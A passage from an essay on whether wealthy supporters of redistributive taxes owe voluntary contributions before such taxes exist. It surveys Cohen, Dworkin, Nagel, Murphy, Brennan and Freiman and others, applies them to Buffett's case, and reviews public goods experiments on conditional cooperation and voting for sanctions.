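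Cohen's first reply to the excuse is roughly that the rich egalitarian can make a huge difference to a fair number of people, and nobody expects her to change the world single-handedly. He points out that "negligible" can mean numerically small or unimportant. If five million people are in dire straits and she rescues twenty of them, the effect is negligible only in the numerical sense. Twenty out of five million is 0.0004%, almost the same proportion as Buffett's extra tax bore to a trillion-dollar deficit. But the twenty people are out of trouble, while nobody can point to a life that improves when the deficit is 0.0005% smaller, so the excuse works much better for Buffett than for her.

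His second reply is that nearly every rich egalitarian already gives something. Suppose one gives $3,400 a year, a twentieth of her fair share of $68,000. If $68,000 is too little to be worth giving, she cannot explain why she gives $3,400.

Whether these replies succeed depends on what kind of egalitarian she is. Prioritarians want the worst-off people to be as well off as possible, and Cohen suspects that most people who call themselves egalitarians are really prioritarians. His first reply is decisive against prioritarians. Relational egalitarians care about the gap itself, so the first row of the table matters most to them. Cohen thinks his second reply still works against them, and he takes their small gifts as a hint that they care more about the badly off than they admit. A relational egalitarian could answer that she gives the $3,400 out of compassion and not for the sake of equality.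 If she is sincere, I don't see what Cohen could say in reply.

### Leaving it to the state

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the most developed version of the view that equality is the state's responsibility. A state claims the right to govern its citizens, so it must treat them with equal concern and respect, which for Dworkin means distributing resources equally. Individuals claim no such right and have no such duty. When the state fails, its citizens are collectively responsible, and each should try to change its policy, for instance by giving time or money to an egalitarian party. But a rich citizen doesn't have to keep giving until she has only what she would have under equality. If rich people had a magical ability to coordinate, they would have to bring about equality together. If she knows that the others won't join in, equality gives her no reason to give her money away.

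Cohen's Gifford lecture raises three doubts about this. First, a government that guaranteed everyone a high minimum income and left the rest to the market would fail to pursue equality, but it would not obviously show contempt for anyone. Second, equality seems to matter even where there is no state. In Dworkin's own thought experiment, immigrants on an island agree to divide its resources equally before they have decided whether to form one. Third, if the duty comes from claiming a right to rule, it is unclear why it should fall on the people as a whole, who may claim no such right.

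The island example is the most damaging because it suggests that Dworkin himself thinks people can owe each other equal shares without a government. It doesn't show that one islander must give up her surplus when the others refuse to divide theirs, so it weakens the excuse without defeating it. But on Dworkin's view, a rich person still owes something to egalitarian politics, and only voting and complaining doesn't meet that obligation.

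### Unequal power

People influenced by Marxism often say that the fundamental injustice is the unequal power of rich and poor, which charity doesn't change. Cohen answers that unequal incomes are unjust too, even if unequal power produces them, and that a rich egalitarian can do something about incomes. He thinks it would be grotesque for her to tell poor people that she won't help them because what she really deplores is the system that made them poor. He also argues that although unequal power may be fundamental as the cause of unequal incomes, much of what makes it unjust is its effect on people's incomes and their chances of enjoying life.

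The Marxist could take the more attractive position that the poor should earn a decent living and keep their self-respect, without depending on the goodwill of the rich. Cohen shares this preference but points out that such a living isn't available to them. They can either receive charity or remain in misery, and the Marxist can hardly claim to prefer that they remain in misery.

This answer succeeds even if the Marxist is right that charity is a poor way to fight inequality. Cohen's challenge always allowed her to give to organisations that promote equality, so she could put her money into changing the system. A reviewer in New Left Review objected that asking high earners to give will achieve little while the economy encourages inequality. That may well be true, but it is no reason for her to keep the money.

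### The burden of deciding to give

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that the state may reasonably tax people to support the poor even though nobody could reasonably expect them to give the same amount voluntarily. Part of his reason was that giving makes "excessive demands on the will", since a donor has to make a hard decision every time, while a taxpayer loses the money without deciding anything.

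Cohen answers that she can decide once, by signing a standing order at her bank. He then separates how difficult an action is from how much it costs. Threading a needle is difficult but costs nothing, while writing a large cheque is easy but costs a lot. Difficulty alone is no reason to refuse something she can do. Cost can be a reason, but she loses the same money whether she gives it or the state takes it. Giving adds only the strain of making up her mind, which he thinks people exaggerate because they confuse it with the loss of the money.

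He illustrates this with a soldier whose comrade will die unless the soldier loses a foot. Cutting off his own foot with a knife would be far worse than letting someone else do it. But suppose an electric blade will cut the foot off five minutes after somebody presses a button. If the soldier agrees that somebody should press it, it can't matter very much to him who presses it. Signing the standing order is like pressing the button.

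In Cohen's best argument, which he worked out partly with Martin Wilkinson, a voter has two forms in a polling booth. One is a vote for the Equality Party, which takes effect only if it is the deciding vote. The other is a standing order, which takes effect only if the party loses, and would take the same amount from her as the party's tax. If she is willing to cast the vote, she therefore cannot refuse to sign the order on the ground that it requires more willpower.

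That removes the psychological burden. But everyone in her position pays if her party wins, whereas she pays alone if it loses. Cohen concedes that this difference could give her a reason to vote for the tax but not sign the standing order.

### Being the only one who pays

Nagel had also mentioned the fear of falling behind other people. If Johnny's father buys him a new bicycle, Molly's father has to explain why she isn't getting one. A rich person who gives away her surplus still belongs, by education and occupation, to a group whose other members have kept theirs, and her children may later resent a sacrifice made for beliefs they don't share. She has to choose to deny them things she could afford. Poor parents don't face that choice, and rich parents wouldn't either under a tax or a general habit of giving.

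A related argument is that the rich egalitarian may keep money as insurance for her children. An equal society would guarantee everyone a decent minimum, but hers does not, so her children could end up worse off than they would ever be in an equal society. Cohen thinks she could reasonably save to protect them, but not spend extravagantly.

Cohen says that the point about relative disadvantage has "some substance", and he also takes seriously an argument from David Lodge's novel *Small World*. Fulvia Morgana, a very rich Italian Marxist, explains that she and her husband know how to be rich with dignity but would not know how to be poor. Cohen finds her ridiculous but thinks she has a point, because people used to wealth may feel constantly deprived in conditions that others would find bearable. How much this matters depends on whether equality is about resources or about how well people's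 lives go. Unlike the worry about the bicycle, it would apply even if all the rich gave up their money together, so it may reduce what each of them should give but does not justify waiting for others.

None of these considerations justifies keeping everything she has. A parent might reasonably keep enough for a child's bicycle and savings account, but being a parent doesn't justify keeping a second house.

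### Keeping the money for its influence

All the excuses so far would make it permissible to keep the money. Cohen last considers arguments that giving it away would be wrong because it would set back the cause. He quickly rejects two of them. He sees no reason why isolated gifts should do harm if general giving would do good, and he finds it wholly implausible that all voluntary help merely makes people dependent.

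The third, which he calls more persuasive in some circumstances, is that a rich egalitarian can do things for equality that she could not do if she gave her money away. Her wealth gets her invited to parties where she can talk to the police commissioner. She can entertain important people in the way they expect, and she has the connections to run for local office. Since she doesn't need to earn a living, she has time for unpaid political work. She can also buy her children an excellent education, bring them up as egalitarians, and so put people with the right values into powerful jobs.

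Cohen himself thought the excuse more credible where a democratic movement for equality is a remote prospect, because influence then depends more on knowing the right people. He found it more credible in the United States than in Britain, where he thought politics had been, at least until recently, somewhat more democratic and less dominated by elites. Where a mass movement could win power, a rich egalitarian might do more for equality by funding it.

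The argument also works only if she uses her access to promote equality and has some prospect of changing decisions, since access alone does nothing for the poor. The access must also depend on her still being rich. If the commissioner would listen to her anyway, because she is a well-known writer or a major donor, she could give the money away and keep her influence.

Then there is the comparison with what the money would do elsewhere. It isn't enough that her influence does some good. It has to do more good than the same money would do for poor families or egalitarian organisations. Suppose that her surplus is *E*, that keeping an amount *k* produces influence worth *I*(*k*) to the cause, and that each dollar given away is worth *v*. She should choose *k* to make

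*I*(*k*) + *v*(*E* − *k*)

as large as possible, which means keeping another dollar only if the influence it adds is worth more than *v*. If she has a surplus of $10 million, and $2 million is enough for the house, the dinners and the free time, then the excuse probably covers the $2 million and not the other $8 million. The first few dinners with the commissioner may matter a great deal, but a larger yacht is unlikely to make him more attentive.

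The excuse lets a rich egalitarian keep her money only because it serves equality, so she also has to spend it as though she held it in trust for that cause, and give it up once it stops being useful. The part of the excuse about her children is the weakest. Cohen himself remarked, when discussing relative disadvantage, that a rich egalitarian's children may well grow up without her beliefs, in which case she will have bought privileges for people who use them like anyone else. She will also find it easy to overrate the benefits of her influence, because they are hard to measure and she is the one estimating them. Critch's lab that builds AGI and uses the proceeds to campaign for rules relies on the same kind of argument.

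Paul (2023), in *Paradoxes of Egalitarianism*, reads Cohen as showing that this is the only excuse likely to clear a wealthy egalitarian of hypocrisy, although Cohen also saw substance in the worry about relative disadvantage. Paul applies the excuse to the financier George Soros, who has promoted welfare-state policies for decades and joined other billionaires in asking Congress to preserve the estate tax. Drawing partly on an investigative journalist's account, Paul says that Soros based his fund offshore, where it escaped American tax, and used a trust to pass wealth to his heirs without paying the estate tax. He suggests that wealth spent on advocacy and charity may be excusable, but that avoiding the taxes one campaigns for may not be. If Paul has the facts right, the influence excuse might still cover tax savings that went into campaigning, but it could hardly cover an untaxed inheritance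 unless the heirs used it to continue the campaign.

### Where Cohen stops

Cohen warned his audience that he would not reach a definite answer on whether a rich egalitarian can reconcile her wealth with her belief in equality. He grants that she may have good reasons for not giving extravagantly, but he doesn't try to say how strong those reasons are in any particular society. He says even less about whether she acts wrongly. He distinguishes what her principles oblige her to do from how severely others should blame her for not doing it, and he does not address blame.

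Some readers have attributed a firmer view to Cohen than he held. In his review *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, Leiter took the book's title to mean that real egalitarians ought to be giving their money away. *The Mythologies of Marxism* (The Mises Review, 2000), a free-market review, more accurately notes that Cohen never says this unequivocally. It then argues that a principle that requires so much of its supporters must be absurd, a conclusion Cohen did not draw.

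Nagel also reviewed the book, and in the passages that Paul quotes, he admitted that he had no answer to the charge of incoherence. He wrote that he could give away everything he earned above the national average and "it wouldn't kill me", but he wasn't going to, and every egalitarian justification he could think of struck him as a rationalization. He remained an egalitarian without claiming that this was consistent with keeping the money. According to Pleasants, one of Nagel's colleagues gave up the belief instead, saying "I guess I'm not an egalitarian".

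## What a supporter of a rule owes before the rule exists

Cohen left open how much a rich egalitarian has to give while her government does nothing. Other philosophers' answers range from nothing to far more than she would pay under the rule she wants.

### Supporting the rule and otherwise living as you like

The American philosopher John Rawls held that principles of justice apply to a society's basic structure, including its property law and tax system, but not to the choices people make within that structure. He thought the government should make the worst-off people as well off as possible. According to Cohen's Gifford lecture, Rawls thought it should do this by setting rules under which people can be as self-seeking as they like and the worst off still do better than they would under any other rules. On this view, a surgeon who takes the best-paid job she can find, pays her taxes and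 votes for just policies has done everything that justice requires of her.

This division of labour is attractive because a tax office can coordinate millions of people, which no individual can, and then leave them free to attend to their families and their own plans. But the argument assumes that the tax office is doing its part. Cohen pointed out that what justice requires of people in a just society is a different question from what it requires of them in an unjust one. If nobody is looking after the worst off, the surgeon can't defend keeping her salary by saying that the government is doing so.

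A rich supporter of higher taxes might say instead that everyone has a right to a private life free of social duties, and that having the poor constantly in mind would be oppressive. Cohen accepts the right but denies that it settles how large her private space should be. After a big donation she could still choose her own religion, food and pastimes, as she could after a heavy tax. The tax she supports would shrink her private space by about as much as the donation, so she can hardly object to donating for that reason.

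The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, defended a state that does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. Cohen reports that Nozick challenged people who want the state to redistribute money by arguing that if helping the badly off matters so much, private charity could do it, and the only reason to prefer a tax is that it also takes money from people who don't want to give.

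Nagel was replying to this challenge when he said that people may accept a tax and still refuse to give. Besides the strain of deciding, he gave as a reason "lack of assurance that others would do likewise". Suppose a hundred people would each pay 10 if the other ninety-nine paid too, and nothing otherwise. A charity appeal would raise nothing, but all hundred would vote for a tax that raised 1,000. For these conditional supporters, the point of compulsion is to assure each that the others will pay.

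Nozick's side still has a case, because the hundred could get the same assurance from a contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed. A real tax also falls on people who oppose it outright, and forcing them to pay needs a separate defence.

It also doesn't follow that a willing person may give nothing in the meantime. Cohen noticed a similar gap in Nagel's argument about willpower. The fact that giving is harder than paying tax may be enough to refute Nozick, but it doesn't justify refusing to give. Similarly, wanting assurance that others will contribute is a good reason to prefer a tax, but someone who has that reason might still owe her own part while she waits.

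### A fair share, whatever the others do

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy considered how much people owe to those in need when others do nothing. Murphy thinks the real fault of utilitarianism is that it makes unfair demands on people who comply when others don't. He thinks the common complaint that it demands too much does little more than affirm the status quo. To remedy the unfairness, he proposes a compliance condition, under which the demands on a person who does her part should not exceed what they would be if everyone did theirs.

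Suppose that ten equally well-off people ought to raise 100 between them for people in need, and five refuse.

| What a willing person owes | Each of the five pays | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| Only support for a rule | 0 | 0 |
| Her fair share (Murphy) | 10 | 50 |
| Her part of whatever the refusers leave unpaid, as well as her own share | 20 | 100 |

More generally, if *n* people should raise a total of *T* and only *m* are willing, Murphy's figure for each willing person is *T*/*n*, however small *m* is. If the willing have to make up the shortfall, each owes *T*/*m*, so a single willing person owes all of *T*.

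The compliance condition sets only a maximum, and paying nothing is within a maximum of 10. The reason for the condition keeps the figure from falling to zero. Murphy objects to making willing people cover other people's shares, and someone who pays 10 covers only her own. She would have owed 10 if all ten had been willing, and the five refusals have not made her poorer or reduced the need.

Two things can lower the figure. First, if the 100 was to build a bridge, 50 may buy nothing useful, and the five would waste their money by paying. That excuse is about waste rather than fairness, and it doesn't apply to food or medicine, where 50 still helps about half as many people. Second, paying 10 alone can hurt more than paying 10 along with everybody else. If all ten pay, none of them falls behind the others when they bid for the same house, but if she pays and her neighbour doesn't, she may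 lose the house as well as the money. Measured by how badly off she ends up, her fair share may then be somewhat less than 10, though it would rarely be nothing.

Many people think she may owe more than 10. *Fairness and Fair Shares* (Horton 2011) discusses two passers-by, Jane and John, who find two children drowning. Each could save one child with little sacrifice, but John refuses. If Jane's duty ends with her fair share, she may save one child and leave the other to drown, and Murphy accepts that conclusion. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a blog post, puts the objection more generally. Murphy thinks we shouldn't have to suffer because other people fail in their duties, but the post replies that people in need shouldn't either, and that their suffering is much more serious than ours would be.

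Horton keeps the idea of a fair share but denies that it is an absolute limit. Murphy had hesitated to call it unfair, in the standard sense, to demand 20 from the willing, because everyone faces the same requirement. Horton replies with the case of a prisoner, Jake, who agrees to a month of extra work in return for extra rations. The warden then demands a second month. If he does the same to all the other prisoners, he is unfair to all of them. In Horton's view, burdens should fall on everyone who ought to contribute, not just on those who do. But unfairness comes in degrees, and other considerations can outweigh it. Jane would lose very little by saving the second child, so she must save both. If the second rescue would ruin her, she might be entitled to stop at one. On this view, each willing person among the ten owes her 10, and whether she owes another 10 depends on how much she would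 miss it and what it would buy.

Horton's argument is stronger, but he and Murphy are both discussing a duty to help people that exists whether or not the law requires it. Someone who thinks nobody owes extra tax until the law imposes it could accept either argument and still pay nothing extra, because there would be no existing burden to share.

### Do the same excuses cover campaigning?

Brennan and Freiman (2020), in *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't Be So Rich*, argue that people who offer the usual excuses for not giving cannot consistently believe in a duty to support just institutions. With its steps spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

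1. Rich egalitarians say that they needn't give, because one gift changes little, because giving is a burden, or because others won't do the same.
2. Working for just institutions is no different. One person's vote or donation to a party changes little, costs something and comes with no assurance that others will join in.
3. So if these excuses are good ones, nobody has a duty to work for just institutions either.
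4. But Rawls's followers believe that everyone has that duty.
5. So they must give up either the duty or the excuses.

In *Against Champagne Socialists*, a magazine version of their argument, Brennan and Freiman (2022) point out that Senator Bernie Sanders asks people to vote for him even though no single vote will decide the election.

The argument depends on step 2, which is more convincing for some of the excuses than for others. One excuse is that a single gift changes little. A gift is certain to do a little good, while a vote or a newspaper article has a small chance of doing a great deal. The Buffett rule would have raised nearly a thousand times as much as Buffett's own extra tax. If his campaigning made the bill even 0.1 percentage points more likely to pass, it was worth about as much to the Treasury, on average, as a cheque from him for that tax. He can therefore say that campaigning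 is worth doing and writing the cheque is not. A voter in a district where one party always wins cannot say this, and Brennan and Freiman are right about her.

Voting is also a much smaller burden than giving. It takes an hour, while a rich person's fair share in Cohen's imaginary society was $68,000 a year, so someone can have a duty to vote without having a duty to give that much.

Voting and giving differ most in whether other people's failure to contribute is an excuse. A vote for a tax costs the voter nothing unless the tax passes, and then everyone it covers has to pay. A supporter who is willing to pay only if others do therefore has a reason not to pay alone, but no reason to withhold her vote. Campaigning falls between the two. A campaigner gives up money and weekends whether she wins or loses, and if she wins, people who didn't campaign benefit just as much. Anyone who refuses on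 principle to bear burdens that others are shirking should therefore refuse to campaign too.

Brennan and Freiman's argument succeeds against people who think small contributions never count and people who won't make any sacrifice alone, but not against someone who makes modest sacrifices to vote and campaign yet won't pay a large tax by herself. She still has to explain where she draws the line, since she has already agreed to bear some burdens that others avoid.

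Their most memorable example has a similar limit. A host divides a pie badly among a hundred guests. Ninety-eight eat their slices at once, which leaves you with a giant slice and Mary with a tiny one, and she asks whether you might share. It would be absurd to refuse because the overall distribution of pie will stay unjust. The example is a good reply to the excuse that one gift changes little, but it doesn't test the complaint that others are refusing to do their part, because the other guests have no pie left to share. To test that complaint, it would need fifty guests with giant slices who refuse to share any. Mary would still have a claim on some of your pie, though perhaps not on enough to make up for what the fifty owe.

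Brennan and Freiman answer the complaint that others aren't giving by describing a kidnapper who won't release the children he holds until all other kidnappers release theirs. His excuse is ridiculous because he is wronging the children, but it is disputed whether a rich egalitarian wrongs anyone by keeping her lawful income. They respond by comparing her surplus to a neighbour's dropped wallet, which you should return without waiting for the police. Pleasants objected to a similar comparison with stolen goods in Brennan and Freiman's journal article. He argued that stolen goods belong to a particular person and almost everyone condemns keeping them, whereas the rich egalitarian only passes up a chance to act alone on a principle that few people share. He added that if egalitarianism is true, rich people who reject it owe just as much as those who accept it, so it is odd to criticize only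 the believers.

Brennan and Freiman allow one exception, for competitions. They think Sanders may accept private donations while calling for publicly funded elections, because refusing them would make him less likely to win and change the rules. They deny that distributive justice is such a competition, since egalitarians are trying to help the poor, not to beat anyone. The exception will matter more for AI companies in a race than for billionaires.

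The 2020 summary of their article says that a rich egalitarian owes most of her income, while the magazine version says that she owes her fair share, meaning the amount she thinks the state should tax away. The second standard fits their argument better because it comes from her own beliefs. They report that Sanders paid 26% of his income in tax in 2018 while campaigning for policies under which he would have paid more than 40%, and that he deducted $18,950 in charitable gifts, or 3.3% of his income. That implies an income of about $574,000, so the 14-point gap in tax comes to roughly $80,000. By the second standard, he gave a little under a quarter of what he owed.

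### How faithful is faithful enough?

Macleod thinks a quarter might be enough. He sorts conduct into bad, decent, good and heroic, and counts everything except the bad as permissible. His example is a rich socialist who believes in equal opportunity, reciprocity between citizens, democracy, and leaving most redistribution to public institutions. She gives part of her surplus to socialist causes and spends most of the rest on her own projects. She would willingly pay her share if enough of her fellow citizens backed reform, but she won't take on burdens that others like her avoid.

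In Macleod's view she behaves decently. She would do better to give away her whole surplus, which would be good but not heroic. But keeping some of it doesn't betray her principles, because they include respect for the decisions of a reasonably fair democracy, even unjust ones. A professed socialist who gave nothing would act wrongly, though Macleod says he assumes this without arguing for it. In the example of the ten people, paying 10 would be good, paying nothing would be bad, and paying 3 or 4 might be decent. He offers no way to find exactly where decent conduct begins.

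Macleod compares the rich socialist to a player who knows that the rules of a game unfairly favour him. The player supports changing the rules but plays by them in the meantime, and Macleod wouldn't even call him a poor sport. The comparison is vulnerable to Brennan and Freiman's point about competitions, because the poor are not the socialist's opponents. Macleod's appeal to democracy is stronger, since it explains why she needn't regard her surplus as somebody else's property.

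A rich follower of Nozick can't make the same appeal. He knows that conquest, slavery and fraud helped produce today's distribution of property, and he believes that no vote can override property rights. By his own principles, his surplus resembles stolen goods, so he should hand it over even if other libertarians keep theirs.

The trouble with Macleod's solution is that anyone can make her principles easier to satisfy by adding one that permits what she was going to do anyway. His socialist avoids the suspicion of having done this only because she accepts democratic decisions that cost her money as well as those that save her money.

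According to Pleasants, political responsibility is light, since it only requires people to obey good laws and occasionally support them. A personal duty to promote equality would be more demanding because it would never end. Someone with this duty would have to keep asking what salary to accept, where to invest, and how much to save and give, and could never be sure she had done enough.

He nevertheless doubts that this lets people leave justice to institutions. Most of us expect an employer who has voted for a law against racial discrimination to watch for bias in her own hiring too. Brennan and Freiman make a similar point about an employer who goes on discriminating because her own decisions barely affect the national problem, and they note that even Rawls thought justice forbids universities to discriminate and churches to burn heretics. An employer can stop discriminating without giving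 up anything she was entitled to, which may not be true of a rich person who gives away her income. But the parallel shows that defenders of the division of labour need a reason that applies to money in particular.

The size of the sacrifice can't be the whole reason. As *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable* observes, respect for property can also be extremely demanding. If a cruise ship sinks in freezing water and other passengers have bought all the life preservers, respect for property requires someone without one to die rather than steal. Supporters of a specific tax also have less reason than supporters of equality in general to complain that their duty has no limit, because the tax they propose has a rate. Once Buffett had paid his $5 million, he would have met his duty for the year.

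### Practising what one preaches

Paul credits Saul Smilansky with analysing the general question in "On Practicing What We Preach" (1994), six years before Cohen applied it to wealthy egalitarians. Paul adds to this by examining which rules such people support and how they behave towards rules that already exist.

His complaint that George Soros avoided taxes he campaigned for raises a different problem from Buffett's failure to pay extra voluntarily. A billionaire who won't pay a proposed tax early can say that he is waiting for others to pay it too, but one who campaigns to keep the estate tax and then uses a trust to escape it can't say this, because the tax is already law. Even Rawls's division of labour gives him little excuse, since it requires people to support and comply with just rules in return for the freedom to live as they like.

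Paul also argues that rich egalitarians prefer taxes that hardly affect them. Most large fortunes grow through gains that their owners haven't yet turned into income, so they largely escape income tax. He puts expected revenue from estate and gift taxes in 2019 at only $23 billion out of $3.6 trillion in federal tax revenue, and he names Buffett and Soros among the billionaires who have nothing to fear from the left. He goes too far when he says that nobody of consequence has proposed to take wealth itself, as California's debate over a wealth tax on billionaires shows. But he has found a weakness in using a fair share as the test, because people who advocate a milder rule owe less under it. A billionaire who advocates a small tax can pass the test by paying very little.

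### What Buffett would owe

The ordinary defence of Buffett relies on the view that he owes nothing beyond support for the rule. Verdict's column said so almost in those words, and Bloomberg View's "I will if you will" leads to the same figure for as long as his peers hold back. On his 2010 income and the 30% minimum rate, the other views would give him these bills:

| View | Buffett's extra payment per year |
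|---|---|
| Support for the rule is enough | nothing |
| Macleod's adequate fidelity | something, perhaps well under $5 million |
| Murphy's fair share, or the amount that Brennan and Freiman say he should give | about $5 million |
| Making up the shortfall, if half of the millionaires' tax goes unpaid | about $10 million |
| Making up the shortfall, if he alone is willing | about $4.7 billion |

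The last figure is roughly what Pat Buchanan demanded. Few people who think about fairness would require Buffett to pay that much, least of all to reduce a deficit. In Horton's view, a willing person has to make up for what others fail to do only when the extra burden on him is small compared with what is at stake, as it is for Jane. The $5 million is harder to dismiss, since Buffett could pay it without noticing.

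Whether Buffett has already paid what he owes depends on whom he owes. Brennan and Freiman would accept a gift to an effective charity in place of one to the government, and the duty Murphy describes is to people in need, so Buffett's charitable pledge would satisfy both views many times over. He falls short only if he owes the money to the Treasury, and the best reason to think so is his own complaint that he paid a lower tax rate than the other people in his office.

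## Why someone can back a rule and still refuse to go first

Bloomberg View's "I will if you will" assumes that a person can sensibly want to make everyone pay while keeping his own money until that happens. Economists test this kind of assumption with a public goods game, in which people choose how much of their own money to put into a pot that benefits the whole group.

In the standard version, four people hold 20 tokens each, which they can exchange for cash afterwards. Each decides privately how many to contribute. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four, including the person who gave it, so a contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to its giver. A player who gives *g* tokens ends with

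20 − *g* + 0.4 × (everything the four of them gave).

If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20. If all contribute everything, each ends with 32. If only one player contributes everything, that player ends with 8 and the others with 28. The table shows one player's result when everybody gives all or nothing.

| Others who give everything | She keeps her tokens | She gives her tokens |
|---|---|---|
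| None | 20 | 8 |
| One | 28 | 16 |
| Two | 36 | 24 |
| All three | 44 | 32 |

In every row, she does 12 better by keeping her tokens. A purely selfish player therefore gives nothing, whatever she expects the others to do.

Now suppose the four can vote on a rule that forces everyone to contribute all 20 tokens. If her vote decides the matter, she ends with 32 instead of 20. If it doesn't, she is no worse off for having voted for it. So she votes for the rule, and if it fails she keeps her tokens. These choices are consistent because her vote can change what all four do, while her own contribution changes only what she does.

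She would do best, though, if the rule bound everyone but her, which would leave her with 44, so she will take an exemption if she can get one. She would also accept a rule that bound her and only two of the other three players. Each of the three would end with 24, more than the 20 they would have without the rule, although the player left out would get 44. If the rule bound only two players, each of them would end with 16 and would be better off without it. In general, if each contributed token pays *q* to every player and the rule makes *m* players contribute all their tokens, a selfish player bound by it gains when *qm* is greater than 1.

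Buffett's tax fails that test. On the official estimate, it would have raised about $15 a year for each person in the country, and it would have cost him about $5 million. A selfish Buffett would have opposed it unless he valued the praise at several million dollars a year. His support is some evidence that he cares about more than his own money, whereas the same vote from a player in the four-person game would be no evidence of that.

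### What assurance changes

A conditional supporter faces the same payments but cares how she compares with other people. She dislikes profiting from others' contributions when she has kept her own tokens, and she dislikes being the only one to contribute. In either case, the gap between her and the other three is 20 tokens. Suppose that gap bothers her as much as losing 16 tokens would.

| | The other three keep | The other three give |
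|---|---|---|
| Selfish player keeps | 20 | 44 |
| Selfish player gives | 8 | 32 |
| Conditional supporter keeps | 20 | 28 |
| Conditional supporter gives | −8 | 32 |

If all four players are like her, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each prefers to contribute once confident that the others will. Everyone giving and everyone keeping are both stable outcomes, because no player wants to be the only one doing the opposite of the rest. All four prefer that everyone gives, and only doubt about each other prevents it. For the conditional supporter, a promise she trusts works as well as a law. The same promise gives the selfish player a chance to collect 44, so it takes a penalty to change what he does.

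The conditional supporter may need a great deal of assurance. If she thinks that the other three will either all give or all keep, she has to be more than 87.5% sure that they will give. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, use a model of this kind, in which a conditional supporter gives only if the share of free riders she expects among the others is below

(*q* − 1 + *β*) / (*α* + *β*).

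Here *β* measures how much she minds being ahead of other people, and *α* how much she minds being behind. Both are 0.8 in the table, which makes the limit 12.5%. The model assumes that *β* is below 1 and that *α* is at least as large as *β*, so when *q* is 0.4 the limit is always below 20%, and one known free rider among the other three is enough to stop her. Real people are less rigid because they can give part of their tokens, but the model explains how a group of mostly willing people might raise nothing.

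The selfish player and the conditional supporter would both leave the box on a Massachusetts tax form blank, and both can vote for the rule and pay once it passes. They behave differently only when others give voluntarily.

### How common conditional supporters are

The best-known attempt to tell the two apart avoids this problem by asking people what they would do in situations that may never arise. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 Zurich undergraduates play the four-person game for money. Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do, then filled in a table stating how much he or she would give for each whole-number average the other three might contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll picked one person in each group whose table would count, and for the other three the first decision counted. Since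 anyone's table might be used, careless or insincere answers could cost money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Of the 44 students, 22 gave more as the others gave more. Another 13 wrote zero in every row, including the one where everyone else gave everything. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and gave less and less beyond that. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

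Conditional supporters were common, but only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and colleagues called this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias". Their sample was small and came from one university, but *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and again found that conditional support was the most common pattern and that free riding was frequent. It also found that people who give more than a minimal amount whatever the others do are very rare. A campaigner who pays a full share alone, and keeps paying when nobody joins in, would be unusual by this standard.

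The students' first decisions complicate the claim that free riders and conditional supporters look alike. Without knowing what anyone else would do, the conditional supporters gave an average of 8.4 tokens, while those with a zero in every row gave 2.0. So in a group of strangers, someone who gives nothing is more likely to be a free rider than someone who gives 10. But the students had no reason to think the others would give nothing. If a millionaire knows that almost nobody sends the Treasury extra money, his failure to send any is weaker evidence that he is a free rider.

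Willing people can also learn to stop giving. Suppose three players start by giving 10 tokens each and then match the average that the rest of the group gave in the previous round, while a fourth never gives anything. The three each give 10, then 6.7, then 4.4, then 3, and by the tenth round about a quarter of a token. With the self-serving bias, their contributions would fall faster. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this is why contributions fall in almost all repeated public goods experiments. Someone who arrived in round ten would see four people giving almost nothing and might call them all free riders, although three of them would give everything if the others did.

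### When players can vote for a rule

In *Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes*, Putterman, Tyran and Kamei let players make their own rules. Players were in groups of five, and each token contributed returned 0.3 to every member. Everyone ended with 20 if nobody gave and 30 if everybody gave everything, but a lone free rider among four full contributors got 44. After four rounds without any rule, each group voted on whether to fine people for keeping tokens or for contributing them, how large the fine should be and how much to exempt from it. They voted again every four rounds of the 24-round game and could not talk to each other.

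A player gains 0.7 by keeping a token, so a fine of more than 0.7 on every token kept makes contributing all 20 the best choice for everyone, including players who gave nothing in the first four rounds. The instructions contained no hint that such a fine would be useful, and a group could vote to fine contributors instead. Most groups still learned to choose fines that made full contribution the best choice. In comparison groups that never got to vote, contributions declined as usual.

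Before the main game, the players had filled in tables like those of the Zurich students. The more cooperative players voted for effective fines more often, although in theory selfish players have just as much reason to. Politically conservative players and those who scored lower on a short intelligence test voted for them less often. Voting for a binding rule is therefore a weak sign of willingness to contribute. The fines reduced or removed the gap between what cooperative and selfish players gave, so someone who pays only once a rule is in force reveals very little about what he would have done without it.

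Other experiments bound groups in different ways. *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game* (Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer, 2014) found that a binding unanimous vote raised significantly more than individual gifts did for a good that the group received only if its total reached an uncertain threshold. In Hamman, Weber and Woon's *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, groups elected one member to decide for everyone. They tended to choose public-spirited delegates, replaced those who didn't make everyone contribute in full, and generally reached full provision. But sometimes a bare majority made the rest of the group pay while sparing itself. A selfish player would like that outcome best, so someone who supports compulsion may want it only for other people.

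In all these games, full cooperation makes the players richer. *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good* (Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál, 2025) studied a case closer to a tax on the rich, where contributors get nothing back. Participants could spend part of their money on offsetting carbon emissions, and they knew that the other two members of their group would later see their photograph next to the amount. They first chose freely, then chose again under each of two compulsory minimums, 10% and 30% of their money. A majority vote decided which minimum would apply in half the groups, and a random draw decided in the other half.

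The same people made choices before and after a minimum contribution applied. Those who had freely given no more than the minimum rose to it and went no further. Those who had given more cut their contributions, under both the 10% and the 30% rule. The 30% minimum still raised the total because it pulled up so many people who had given little, but the 10% minimum reduced it. For example, if one participant drops from 25% to 12% while another is forced up from nothing to 10%, the total falls.

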